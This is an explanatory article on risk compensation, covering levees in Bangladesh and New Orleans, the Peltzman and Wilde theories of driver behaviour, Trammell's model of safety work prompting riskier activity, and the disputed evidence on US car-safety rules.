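# Risk compensation: when protection from a hazard leads people to take on more of it

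## What is risk compensation, and how could protection raise total harm?

Risk compensation means taking more risk in response to a protection. Drivers with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, and families may build on a floodplain once a levee, an embankment along a river or coast, keeps out ordinary floods. The added risk cancels some of the protection's benefit. In principle, it could cause more deaths or losses than there would have been without the protection. Researchers have looked for the effect in floods, wildfires, road traffic and health, and in each field they disagree about its size.

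New levees went up in the village of Char Jabbar, Bangladesh, in 1964, and many people moved onto the land behind them. In November 1970 a tropical cyclone sent water over the levees, and about 6,000 people died. Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2020) retell the case from earlier accounts in *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* as an example of how building levees can raise losses.

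This case alone doesn't show whether the levees caused more deaths than they prevented. Without them, the settlers might have lived on other low ground that the same cyclone flooded, and the levees may have kept out smaller floods in earlier years. To judge, we would need to know how often floods would have reached people without the levees, how many people would have been in their path, and how badly they would have been harmed.

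### The arithmetic of harm

Disaster researchers' standard terms for these things are hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is the dangerous event or process, such as a flood, a fire or a crash. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, an introduction from the United Nations' disaster-reduction office, counts human activities as hazards alongside natural processes. Exposure is the people, property or activity that the hazard can reach. Vulnerability is the share of the exposed people or property that the hazard kills or destroys when it strikes. A house on stilts and a house on the ground can have the same exposure to a flood but very different vulnerability.

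Residual risk is the risk that remains after a protection is in place, for example from a flood higher than the levee. UNDRR's glossary entry *Disaster risk* (2017) adds that a community therefore has to maintain its capacity for emergency response and recovery even when its protections work.

Multiplying three of these quantities gives the harm to expect in an average year:

expected yearly harm = probability × exposure × vulnerability

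Probability here means the chance that the hazard strikes in a given year. FEMA, the United States' emergency-management agency, uses the formula in its *Expected Annual Loss* for 18 natural hazards, multiplying exposure, yearly frequency and the share of value that past events suggest will be lost. It values each death at $11.6 million so that it can add deaths to losses of buildings and crops. For example, if a hypothetical town has $200 million of houses on a floodplain and a 1% yearly chance of a flood that would destroy 30% of their value, the expected harm is $600,000 a year.

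A calculation of this kind describes one moment. Risk compensation is a claim about what happens next: when a protection lowers the probability, exposure or vulnerability may go up in response. Write p, E and V for the three factors, with 0 for the time before the protection and 1 for the time after. Harm rises if

p₁ × E₁ × V₁ > p₀ × E₀ × V₀

and dividing both sides by p₁ × E₀ × V₀ gives the break-even condition:

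(E₁ × V₁) / (E₀ × V₀) > p₀ / p₁

So total harm rises only if exposure times vulnerability grows by a larger factor than the probability falls. If a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, exposure times vulnerability has to grow more than tenfold for total harm to rise. If the town triples in size and its houses are as sturdy as before, its average yearly harm falls by 70%.

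The same reasoning covers protections that act on vulnerability. Suppose a safety device in cars cuts deaths per crash by 40%, to 0.6 of what they were. Total deaths equal crashes times deaths per crash, so they rise only if crashes increase by a factor of more than 1/0.6, or by more than 67%. If a device removes a fraction r of the deaths per crash, total deaths stay the same when crashes rise by a fraction r/(1 − r). Weak protections are therefore much easier to cancel than strong ones. An 11% rise in crashes is enough to cancel a device that removes 10% of deaths per crash, but crashes would have to increase tenfold to cancel one that removes 90%.

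Expected harm can exceed its level before the levee well before a town has grown tenfold, because a levee does not make all floods rarer by the same factor. It stops floods lower than its crest and leaves higher ones about as frequent as before. Suppose a town has a 10% yearly chance of a small flood that destroys 5% of its property, and a 1% chance of a large flood that destroys half. Each kind of flood destroys an average of 0.5% of the town's property a year, for a total of 1%. A levee that stops every small flood cuts the yearly chance of flooding from about 11% to 1%, but it only halves the expected harm. If the value of the town's property then more than doubles, expected harm is higher than before the levee.

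The break-even condition still holds in this example. The average flood that gets through is now 5.5 times as destructive as the average flood used to be, so exposure needs only to double to reach the required factor of 11. Vulnerability rises because the floods that still get through are the more destructive ones, not because anyone has become careless.

### How much of the benefit disappears

The offset is the share of a protection's expected benefit that added risk takes away. Here is what different responses would do to the device that cuts deaths per crash by 40%:

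| Rise in crashes | Change in total deaths | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| none | −40% | 0% |
| 20% | −28% | 30% (partial) |
| 67% | about 0 | about 100% (full) |
| 100% | +20% | 150% (more than full) |

Offset is partial anywhere between 0 and 100%, and total harm rises only when offset exceeds 100%. A device can still do good when drivers respond to it by taking more risk, though people often assume otherwise. In the second row of the table, crashes rise by a fifth, but the device still prevents most of the deaths its engineers hoped it would.

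A chapter from a textbook on road safety, Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), writes the relation as a formula:

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × change expected if nobody alters their behaviour

The number f measures how road users respond, and the offset is −f. f can also be positive, which means that people respond to a measure with extra care and safety improves by more than the engineers expected. The chapter suggests, for example, that fastening a seat belt might remind some drivers that they could crash.

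In one experiment described in the chapter, drivers waited in a stationary car and judged the last moment at which they would still cross in front of an oncoming one. The experimenters could switch the car between strong and weak acceleration. Strong acceleration gave the drivers an extra half second of safety margin, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting tighter gaps, an offset of 74%. The chapter also cites a comparison, published in 1972, of 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones. Relative to the number of people crossing, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians at the painted crossings. The chapter takes this as clear evidence of a more than full offset. That conclusion seems premature, since a city may well paint the crossings that were already more dangerous.

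The chapter also objects to the term "risk compensation" because it names an explanation before anyone has shown that the explanation is right. Its proposed replacement, "human behavior feedback", never displaced the older term. The objection is still a good one, because total harm can rise after a protection is introduced in several ways, some of which don't involve compensation.

### Four routes to added harm

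The most familiar way protection could raise total harm is by making people less careful. The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case about cars. His *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) argued that the safety rules of the day had made accidents less harmful to drivers and so encouraged them to take more risk. Risk compensation in response to safety regulation is still called the Peltzman effect. *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, a Clemson University news article, points out that a driver who uses the added safety to save time also endangers pedestrians and cyclists, who got no new protection. Less careful behaviour is also the main worry about health protections.

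The second route is that more people and property move into reach of the hazard. Total harm can then rise because more people are exposed, even if each newcomer is as careful as the old residents and faces a smaller risk than they did. Levees are the main example. *Sociohydrology*, a 2019 review of research on how societies and water affect each other, credits the geographer Gilbert White with spotting the pattern in the 1940s. Kates, Colten and colleagues (2007), in *Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina*, apply it to that city, where levees built after Hurricane Betsy in 1965 doubled the protected area and new suburbs followed. Floodwalls failed when Katrina struck in 2005, and water covered about 80% of the city. Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, argues that the federal government greatly increased the potential for catastrophic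 loss by trying to make hazardous areas safer, and calls this the safe development paradox.

The hazard itself can also grow, whether or not anyone behaves differently. Wildfires are the standard example, because putting out fires today can leave more fuel for later ones. Levees similarly increase the flood hazard for people across the river by confining the water to a narrower channel, where it runs higher and faster. According to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, the US Army Corps of Engineers has known this since at least 1852. ProPublica describes a levee at Valley Park that forces water higher on the opposite bank of the Meramec River and upstream.

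Finally, protection stops the small events that keep people prepared. People who live with frequent floods learn to move their belongings, heed warnings and leave in time, and flood deaths in many places have fallen as they learned. Behind a high levee, people get less practice and trust the levee more, so they are less ready for a rare large flood. Ferdous and colleagues studied this along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where some stretches have had better levees than others since the 1960s. In the 2017 flood, death rates were somewhat higher in the better protected places. These are deaths per resident, so population growth cannot explain the gap. But the rates were between 1 and 3 deaths per 100,000 residents in areas of roughly 70,000 to 160,000 people, so the whole comparison probably rests on about nine deaths. Ferdous and colleagues advise treating it with caution.

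In most real cases, protection adds to harm in more than one way. A levee can encourage people to build houses behind it, make them less prepared for floods, and push water onto their neighbours. Putting out wildfires can let fuel build up and also make a wooded hillside seem like a reasonable place to build. If better safety methods led an AI developer to release a more capable system sooner and to more users, both the hazard and the exposure to it would grow, even if the developer were as careful as before.

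Keeping the routes separate is useful because the evidence and remedies differ. Deaths per resident may not change when the population doubles, and total losses alone don't show whether the population doubled or became less prepared. Limits on building can limit exposure but don't reduce the fuel on the forest floor.

### Moral hazard and crowding out

Risk compensation is often confused with two other ideas from economics, moral hazard and crowding out. Suppose the government raises the levee that protects a homeowner. If she turns her basement into a flat because floods now come less often, that is risk compensation. If she does it because disaster relief would pay for much of the damage, that is moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. If she stops maintaining her own pump and flood barriers because the government now does that job, that is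 crowding out, which means doing less to protect oneself because others do more.

Risk compensation can occur even when people bear all of their own losses. The homeowner might convert the basement even if she had to pay for all the damage herself. In practice the motives are hard to separate, because levees and relief tend to arrive together. Kates and colleagues note that individual victims now lose less than they used to because the wider society absorbs part of the loss through relief and insurance. A town that grows behind a federal levee may be responding to the levee, to the prospect of federal aid, or to both. It is similarly hard to tell why preparedness fades, since a household may stop preparing because it has forgotten what a flood is like or because it thinks someone else is dealing with the risk.

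### More harm can still mean more welfare

A protection can raise total harm and still leave people better off once the value of the added activity is counted. People take the added risk because they get something for it. The driver gets home sooner, and the family gets a house near work on flat, cheap land. If aeroplanes had stayed as dangerous as the first ones, hardly anybody would fly and fewer people would die in crashes each year, but few people would call that a better world.

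The Jamuna study found signs of this. The better protected areas had less annual damage from ordinary floods, more investment and higher farm incomes. In the protected rural area 42% of people had electricity, against 21% in the unprotected one, though the levee may not explain the whole gap. In New Orleans, growth behind the levees was part of the plan, and the project's justification counted the expected benefits of new development, so on that view the added exposure was a large part of the levees' purpose.

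The argument from welfare is strongest when the people who take the added risk also bear it and know roughly how large it is. Pedestrians don't benefit from a driver's extra speed, nor does the town on the opposite bank benefit from a levee. Misjudging the risk is just as serious a problem. Ferdous and colleagues cite research on California's Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta, where residents behind a levee built for a 200-year flood (one with a 0.5% chance in any year) ignored or vastly underestimated the remaining risk. People who believe a levee has removed the danger may pay more for a house behind it than the house is worth to them, so the added development can lower welfare as well as raise harm.

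## Why would anyone answer more safety with more risk, and how far can it go?

Peltzman explained the response to safer cars as a trade-off between speed and safety. A driver who speeds up gains time and perhaps some enjoyment, but is more likely to be injured. Seat belts reduce that added risk, so some drivers will go faster, just as shoppers buy more apples when the price falls.

### Safety as a price cut

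Peltzman called what drivers gain by taking more risk "driving intensity", which could include speed, following closely or overtaking on a bend. A hostile review, *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, describes his theory as a "demand for risk" that varies with this intensity.

The theory predicts some offset but not how much. EconLog's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* compares it to the law of demand. If the price of apples halves, people buy more apples, but they spend more on them only if they buy more than twice as many. Expected harm corresponds to spending here, so this is the same as the break-even condition.

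A small model shows how a sensible driver might end up with a partial offset. Suppose she wants to keep the combined cost of time and danger as low as possible on each kilometre:

cost per kilometre = T/v + h × v²

Here v is her speed, T is the value she puts on an hour, and h × v² is the expected harm from crashes per kilometre, which grows with the square of speed. The cost is lowest where v³ = T/(2h). If a safety device halves h, her best speed rises by 26%, and the harm per kilometre falls to 0.5 × 1.26², or 79% of its old level. Harm would have fallen by 50% if she had kept to her old speed, but it falls by only 21%, so her faster driving offsets 59% of the expected reduction. She uses only part of the new safety to go faster because each further increase in speed saves less time than the last.

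The road-safety chapter of Science Serving Society describes models of this kind but questions whether drivers think this way. It argues that people who wait for a lift when the stairs are faster, then walk slowly to their cars, are unlikely to start weighing seconds saved against the risk of death once they are driving. In a survey in Kuwait one August, 30% of car occupants were driving around only to keep cool in the air conditioning. This is a good objection to a theory about saving time, but a weaker one to a theory about intensity, since the chapter also says that people drive fast for pleasure.

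Drivers don't need to calculate a risk to respond to it. In a famous thought experiment, a carmaker fits a metal spike to the steering wheel, pointing at the driver's chest. Hardly anyone doubts that drivers would take more care. Science Serving Society agrees that they would also take more care in a car packed with dynamite, but points out that the dynamite turns death from a distant abstraction into a real possibility. A seat belt or airbag changes an already tiny probability, and drivers may not respond to that at all.

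Peltzman estimated that the extra crashes cancelled the benefit to drivers, and that estimate remains controversial. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" that he would now ask an undergraduate to redo. But he stands by the theory and says his critics dispute only the size of the response.

### Wilde's thermostat

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, made a much stronger claim. In *Accident Models* (2011), part of the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of health and safety, he imagines a new cigarette half as deadly as existing ones. Smokers respond by smoking twice as much, so each faces the same risk as before. Fewer people quit and more start, so deaths from smoking go up. But people are willing to risk only so much, so they cut back on other unhealthy habits, and total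 deaths from lifestyle stay about the same.

Wilde called this risk homeostasis, after the way a body or a thermostat holds a temperature steady. In his theory, people have a target level of risk, which depends on what they expect to gain and lose from safe and risky behaviour, and they become more or less careful when the risk they perceive differs from it. Their combined choices produce the year's accidents, which eventually affect how dangerous people think the activity is. This delay makes the accident rate swing around its average, as a slow boiler does with the temperature of a house, but only a change in the target changes the average for good. Wilde concluded that better roads and cars cannot lastingly reduce accidents per hour of driving, or deaths per head, unless people also want to take less risk.

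Peltzman's theory allows an offset of any size, while Wilde's predicts an offset of 100% once people have adjusted all their habits.

Hoyes et al. explain in *Risk homeostasis theory* that people's target level of risk depends on the benefits they get from risky behaviour. Wilde's drivers don't take risks for their own sake, although critics sometimes make it sound as if they crave danger. But this creates a problem for Wilde, because if drivers set their target by weighing costs against benefits, a device that makes speed less dangerous should change the target too, and the new target may not leave them with the same risk as before.

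In the small model above, the driver's harm per hour is h × v³, which always equals T/2, so the safety device doesn't change it. Wilde is right about her if we count harm by the hour, although each trip is 21% safer. If she also spends the same number of hours on the road, and so drives 26% further, her yearly risk doesn't change either. But this result depends on the exact form of the equation. If some of the harm comes from crashes that are equally likely at any speed, and the device halves that harm too, her risk per hour falls. Constant risk is a special case of weighing costs and benefits, and there is no obvious reason why real drivers should fit it.

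### The evidence for a fixed target

Wilde's most interesting evidence comes from Sweden and Iceland, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Serious accidents dropped sharply after the change, then went back to their earlier trend. In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a debate with his critics Robertson and Pless, Wilde argues that drivers were extra careful until they learned that the new system was less dangerous than they had thought. This is good evidence that perceived risk affects driving, but it doesn't show that drivers return to a fixed level of risk after a change that really does make roads safer.

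The ILO Encyclopaedia article also lists cases in which drivers responded to safer roads by driving faster. On two-lane highways in New South Wales, cars went 3.2 km/h faster for every extra 30 cm of lane width. Researchers in Finland put reflector posts along 548 km of randomly selected road and compared it with 586 km without them. Drivers went faster in the dark on the roads with posts, and there was no sign that accidents per kilometre fell. The Finnish result is consistent with drivers fully offsetting the safety benefit, but the lane-width result shows only that drivers speed up.

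In *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, Wilde linked the rise and fall of road deaths per head in seven countries to their economic cycles, and took this to mean that economic conditions change how much risk people will accept. But recessions also reduce traffic, which could lower deaths per head without any change in drivers' attitudes to risk.

The best-known rebuttal is *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, by O'Neill and Williams of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group. They accepted that perceived risk can influence behaviour but could see no way for drivers to hold a national accident rate constant. Drivers have no equivalent of the signal a thermostat sends to a furnace, since none of them waits for last year's accident figures before deciding how fast to go. Someone who buys a car with airbags also has every reason to avoid wrecking it.

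Wilde had pointed out that road deaths per head in the United States showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987, even though deaths per kilometre fell by a factor of about nine. O'Neill and Williams replied that deaths per head fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987 and by another 18% by the time they wrote in 1998, a total fall of about 39%. The lack of a clear trend over the full sixty years does not rule out a long decline at the end.

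Wilde could answer that the target had fallen, which his theory allows. But unless researchers can measure the target separately from the accident rate, he could explain any change in that rate this way, and the theory would predict nothing.

Differences between roads are also hard to explain with a fixed target for risk. Science Serving Society reports that deaths per kilometre on some rural American roads were more than nine times as high as on urban interstate highways, a difference far too large to disappear when the figures are converted to deaths per hour. Most of the 24 safety changes in its survey also had an offset other than the 100% that a fixed target predicts.

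A weaker version of homeostasis, concerning only how safe people feel, could still be true. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, an experimental study from the covid-19 pandemic, distinguishes risk compensation, which concerns the actual probability of harm, from homeostasis, which concerns perceived risk. Drivers on today's motorways might feel as safe as drivers on country roads did in 1920 while being much less likely to die. But this version is little help in predicting whether a protection will save lives.

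Wilde's more useful claim may be that motivating people to avoid accidents works. *Safety Incentive Programmes* (Wilde, 2011) describes a German scheme that paid professional drivers 350 marks for every half-year without an accident that was their fault. Direct accident costs fell to less than a third of their previous level in the first year and stayed there for over three decades. In California, the accident rate fell by 22% in the first year after the state offered drivers a free one-year licence extension for each year without an accident. Wilde admits that bonuses tempt people to hide accidents, but says they hide only minor ones. Peltzman's theory predicts the same results, because losing a bonus makes an accident more expensive. These schemes don't show that better brakes or roads are useless.

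### A model in which safety backfires

Risk homeostasis does not hold as a general law, but an operator who understands the risks perfectly can still respond to a protection by taking on so much more risk that disaster becomes more likely. The economist Philip Trammell showed this with a short model. His example is an AI developer, but the model applies to anyone who runs a risky activity.

Let S be the amount of safety work that others have done and C the amount of activity the operator then chooses, such as how fast to go or how widely to sell a product. The chance of no disaster is

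P = e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. With no activity the chance is 1. If C equals S, it is 0.37. Doubling S lets the operator double C at the same risk.

The operator gets C + k if there is no disaster and 0 if there is. The number k is the value of life without the activity, measured from the disaster as the zero point. Activity is in units of benefit, so one more unit always adds one unit to the payoff. The operator's expected payoff is therefore

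e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

To find the best C, differentiate with respect to C and set the result to zero:

e^(−C/S) × (1 − (C + k)/S) = 0

The first factor is never zero, so C + k must equal S, which gives

C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the operator does best to stay out altogether. One more unit of activity raises the payoff by the proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of avoiding disaster by the proportion 1/S. Otherwise, the operator adds activity until the two proportions are equal.

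Substituting the best C into the first formula gives the chance of no disaster after the operator has responded:

P = e^(−(1 − k/S))

If k is positive, meaning that life without the activity is better than the disaster, this chance falls as S rises. Suppose k is 1 and safety work doubles from 2 to 4. The best level of activity then triples from 1 to 3 while the risk of each unit only halves, so the extra activity more than offsets the added safety.

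In practice there is a limit to how much anyone can gain from an activity, so suppose that C cannot go above 9. With k = 1, the model gives:

| Safety work S | Activity C | Chance of no disaster | Operator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 4.07 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.64 | 6.38 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.90 | 9.05 |

The chance of avoiding disaster follows a U shape as S rises. When S is between 1 and 10, safety work leads the operator to increase the activity so much that disaster becomes more likely. Once activity reaches its cap, further safety work reduces the risk, as intended. But even when S is 90, disaster is more likely than it was when the activity was too dangerous to start.

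Trammell uses aeroplanes to explain the U shape. Early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flying worthwhile. Later improvements made each flight much less likely to crash, and airlines had little reason to use up the gain by flying recklessly, which would have saved passengers only a few minutes and a little money. The comparison isn't perfect, because activity in the model includes the number of flights. Total risk falls on the right-hand side of the U only if the risk per flight falls by a larger factor than the number of flights grows.

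The operator's expected payoff rises with each row of the table. This is true in general, because an operator that gets more safety work can always keep its activity unchanged and benefit from the lower risk. It would choose more activity only if it expected to be better off that way.

### When outsiders bear the loss

That argument covers only the operator. Suppose outsiders get nothing from the activity and would lose 5 in a disaster. The combined payoff is then P × (C + 1 + 5). An operator that ignored the outsiders would choose as before. One that counted their loss as its own would act as if k were 6 and stay out until S passed 6.

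| Safety work S | Combined payoff if the operator ignores outsiders | Combined payoff if it counts them | Chance of no disaster if it counts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.49 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.10 | 6.70 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 9.56 | 9.56 | 0.64 |
| 90 | 13.57 | 13.57 | 0.90 |

Safety work can now leave people worse off overall. Raising S from 1 to 2 raises the operator's payoff by 0.21 and lowers the outsiders' by nearly 2. With plenty of safety work, the problem goes away in this example, because the activity is worth running at full scale even when the outsiders' losses are included. The outsiders' expected payoff is still lower than it would be without the activity, unless the operator compensates them.

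The kind of protection also affects how much compensation harms others. In Traynor's model (*The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities*, 2003), people always compensate to some extent, and rules that reduce a person's loss in each accident increase the harm to others, while rules that reduce the number of accidents lower it. For example, a seat belt doesn't protect a pedestrian hit by a faster car, but better brakes may save both the pedestrian and the driver. O'Neill and Williams expect drivers to respond to brakes and headlights, whose effects they can feel, but not to airbags, which they don't notice until they crash. If they are right, there is less reason to worry, because people compensate least for the protections that are most dangerous to others in Traynor's model.

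### How much depends on the assumptions

While activity is below its cap, the direction of the curve depends on k. If k is 0, meaning the operator minds a disaster no more than never having started, the chance of no disaster stays at 0.37 however much safety work is done. This is another special case in which Wilde's prediction holds. If k is negative, meaning the operator would rather have the disaster than go without the activity, safety work reduces the risk even though activity grows.

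The table already drops the least realistic assumption, unlimited benefit, by including a cap. Without the cap, the chance of no disaster would keep falling towards 0.37 and never recover. The cap makes the offset partial for the same reason as in the speed model above, where each increase in speed brings a smaller gain.

The result also depends on the formula for the chance of no disaster. In Trammell's formula, risk starts to climb straight away, which may be unrealistic because small amounts of most activities are almost harmless. He also considers P = 1 − C²/S, in which small amounts carry almost no risk. If k is 0, the operator then keeps the chance of no disaster at two-thirds whatever S is. If k is positive, the chance falls from near 1 towards two-thirds as S grows, so safety work still backfires but does less damage.

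He mentions S/(C + S) as another possibility. Under this formula, with k = 1 and a cap of 9, the operator keeps C at 0 until S passes 1, then raises it straight to 9. The chance of no disaster drops from 1 to about 0.1. More safety work then raises that chance to 0.36 at S = 5 and 0.69 at S = 20.

In all these formulas, safety work makes large amounts of activity safer by more than it does small amounts, at least until the risk is already very low. This makes extra activity more attractive. Other kinds of safety work don't have this effect. For example, a part may be equally likely to break however hard the operator runs the machine. Making that part more reliable multiplies the chance of no disaster by the same number at every level of activity, so the best level doesn't change. The offset is then zero for anyone already operating, though some new operators might start up.

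Neill (1993), in *A Theoretic Reappraisal of the Offsetting Behavior Hypothesis*, argues that for households, too, the way accidents depend on precautions may guarantee that a regulation lowers the accident rate. We can then predict the direction of the effect without knowing much about how consumers behave. Hause (2006), in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, derives exact conditions for a more than full offset and finds that stronger risk aversion makes the offset relatively larger, which makes sense because people who dislike risk are the ones it holds back most.

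### Misjudged safety and slow responses

Trammell's operator knows the true risk. If it instead believed that twice as much safety work had been done as really had, it would choose C = 2S − k. With S at 2, activity would be 3 rather than 1, and the chance of no disaster would be 0.22 rather than 0.61. This constant exaggeration makes disaster more likely at each level of S below the cap, but more safety work still moves the risk in the same direction as before.

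The offset grows if people overrate an improvement, for example by believing that risk has fallen to a quarter when it has only halved. It shrinks if they underrate the improvement and disappears if they don't notice it. Misjudgement also matters less when safety hardly restrains the operator. If S is 10 or more, an operator that doubles its estimate of safety still runs at the cap of 9. But an operator that halves its estimate at S = 10 chooses 4 and has a 0.67 chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 0.41 for one that estimates S correctly.

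Wilde also allowed for misjudgement. If people consistently think an activity is safer than it is, the actual risk stays above their target, just as a thermometer that reads too low makes a house too warm. In his theory, errors that people can correct by experience cause only temporary changes.

People also need time to respond. Suppose S rises from 2 to 5 but the operator's activity at first stays at 1. The chance of no disaster rises from 0.61 to 0.82. Once the operator raises its activity to 4, the chance falls to 0.45, lower than before the improvement. A study that ended before the operator responded would make the safety work look very successful.

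Drivers may take years to notice that fewer of their friends get hurt, and governments may take even longer to raise speed limits. Trammell thinks these delays could explain why some of the many studies on compensation find little or none. That is possible, but a delay of unknown length could explain any such finding. To make the argument testable, its supporters would have to say beforehand how long they expect the delay to be. A long delay would also be valuable because the protection would save lives before people compensated for it.

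### Where the offset should be large

Compensation is strongest where fear of the hazard keeps activity far below what people would choose if it were harmless. With S at 2, Trammell's operator does 1 unit of an activity but would like to do 9, so more safety work leads it to do more. With S at 20, it already does all 9. In reality, the change would be more gradual than in the table. Making planes 1% safer wouldn't make pilots 1% more careless, but it might make them slightly more careless.

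Trammell illustrates the difference with heroin and alcohol. Heroin kills fewer people than alcohol, apparently because its danger keeps most people away from it. He expects that if heroin were as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does. But the law and social disapproval also keep people away from heroin, and both might persist even if it were safer.

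Trammell expects the same pattern in driving. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, so fear of a crash holds back valuable speed, and studies of racing find large offsets. An ordinary driver gains much less from extra speed. Trammell guesses that the offset is usually incomplete, partly because most activities are not so far below their limit.

In *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, Bjoernskau argues that drivers need both a motive to compensate and the opportunity. In a traffic jam, for example, drivers with better brakes can't go faster even if they want to.

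## Did mandatory car-safety equipment save lives?

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring safety equipment in new cars. EconLog lists seat belts for every occupant, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, a windscreen that resists penetration, a padded instrument panel and a dual braking system. All of these except the brakes work by making crashes easier to survive.

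Peltzman began his 1975 study by summarising the engineering literature, which implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without the equipment. He thought the engineers had left out both risk compensation and buyers' own demand for safety, which would have led carmakers to fit some of the equipment without regulation.

The estimates also depended on whether people wore their seat belts. According to *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, about 15% of Americans wore seat belts before states began to require it in the 1980s. So for most people in the cars Peltzman studied, the new protection came from the steering column, the windscreen and the padding.

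### Projecting the deaths that would have happened

The rules covered new cars throughout the country, so Peltzman had no unregulated states to use as a comparison and had to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. He fitted an equation to national death rates from the years before regulation, relating them to economic conditions, the number of young drivers and other factors. He then put the later values of those factors into the equation to project the death rate for the years after the rules came in. The gap between the projected and actual rates was his estimate of the rules' effect.

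If the engineers were right and nothing offset the benefit, the actual death rate should have been about a sixth below the projection. Peltzman found almost no gap and concluded that the offset was virtually complete. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), a textbook chapter on unintended consequences, opens with his most confidently stated result, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate."

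Peltzman also separated deaths inside cars from deaths outside them. A padded instrument panel doesn't protect pedestrians, so if more pedestrians die than the equation projects, a likely reason is that drivers have become less careful. His figures suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, as his theory predicts.

The pedestrian result matters more to the case for risk compensation than the unchanged total. A projection from past trends already includes any improvements that carmakers were making by themselves. If the rules only required equipment that carmakers would have fitted anyway, total deaths would match the projection even if the equipment saved lives and drivers behaved no differently. Peltzman's "virtually complete" offset therefore combines risk compensation with safety improvements that buyers would have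 got without regulation. He described the evidence on driving itself more cautiously, as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

### The critics

In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), H. C. Joksch rebuilt Peltzman's national equations and found them so unstable that he considered them useless for prediction. If he was right, Peltzman had no reliable prediction to compare with the actual death rate. Joksch also argued that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily, used some that were correlated with one another, and omitted important factors. He found that Peltzman's cross-sectional analyses, which compared different places at the same time, disagreed with the national equations about important influences on deaths.

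Leon Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) criticizes Peltzman for lumping together different kinds of road user and using poor proxies for some variables. Grouping road users is a problem because more people will die outside cars if motorcycling becomes popular, however carefully car drivers behave. Robertson changed the model to distinguish deaths involving cars from those involving motorcycles, and dropped the proxies he distrusted. He found that the rules had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants and had not affected pedestrian deaths.

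Peltzman published a reply to each of them, but Robertson went on to test the rules without projecting what an unregulated country would have looked like. In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), he used detailed data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, when cars built before and after the rules shared the roads. After allowing for vehicle type and age, he found substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile in the regulated cars. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman had found. Robertson estimated that the federal standards prevented 37,000 deaths over the four years. However, people who drive newer cars may differ from people who drive older ones in ways that the age of the car doesn't capture.

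Graham and Garber (1984) wrote in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* that many researchers shared Peltzman's view that the standards had failed to save lives. Crandall and Graham (1984) used yearly time series, as Peltzman had, in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*. They found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering effects of the equipment appeared to "swamp" it. This partial offset supports Peltzman's theory but contradicts his estimate.

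Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data. He found that the safety rules were important in reducing deaths and saw little or no evidence of offsetting behavior.

Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, reached a conclusion closer to Peltzman's. Their estimates were imprecise, but they judged the offset large enough to matter, weakening the effect of regulation on total deaths. They predicted that the policies of the day would reduce deaths only modestly. But those policies included looser speed limits as well as compulsory restraints, so a modest reduction would not by itself show that drivers were cancelling the benefit of the restraints.

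### Why the same history gave different answers

A projection can go wrong even if every number in the record is right. Suppose a country's road death rate was 8.0 per 100 million miles in year 0, 5.4 in year 10 and 5.0 in year 20, when the government introduced its equipment rules. In year 27 the rate was 4.0. Suppose also that engineers expected the equipment to cut deaths by a sixth, as in the American case. The estimated effect of the rules then depends on how an analyst extends the earlier fall:

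| Projection | Projected rate in year 27 | Actual rate compared with projection | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by the same amount each year as in years 0–20 | 3.95 | 1% higher | 108% |
| Falls by the same percentage each year as in years 0–20 | 4.24 | 6% lower | 66% |
| Falls by the same amount each year as in years 10–20 | 4.72 | 15% lower | 8% |

The first two projections use the same years and differ only in functional form, the shape of the curve the analyst assumes. The last uses the same shape as the first but leaves out the early years, when the rate was falling faster. None of these choices is absurd, but one makes the rules look useless and another makes them look almost as effective as the engineers hoped. Chirinko and Harper found that functional form had a prominent effect on their own estimates.

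The choice of variables matters in a similar way. Suppose incomes rose steadily in the twenty years before the rules, while cars and roads also steadily improved. An equation that attributes the fall in deaths to income may fit those years as well as one that attributes it to the improvements. If income growth then slows and the improvements continue, the two equations will give different projections. With one national death rate a year, even two decades of history provide only 20 observations from which to separate half a dozen influences. Joksch's complaint about correlated variables concerned this kind of problem.

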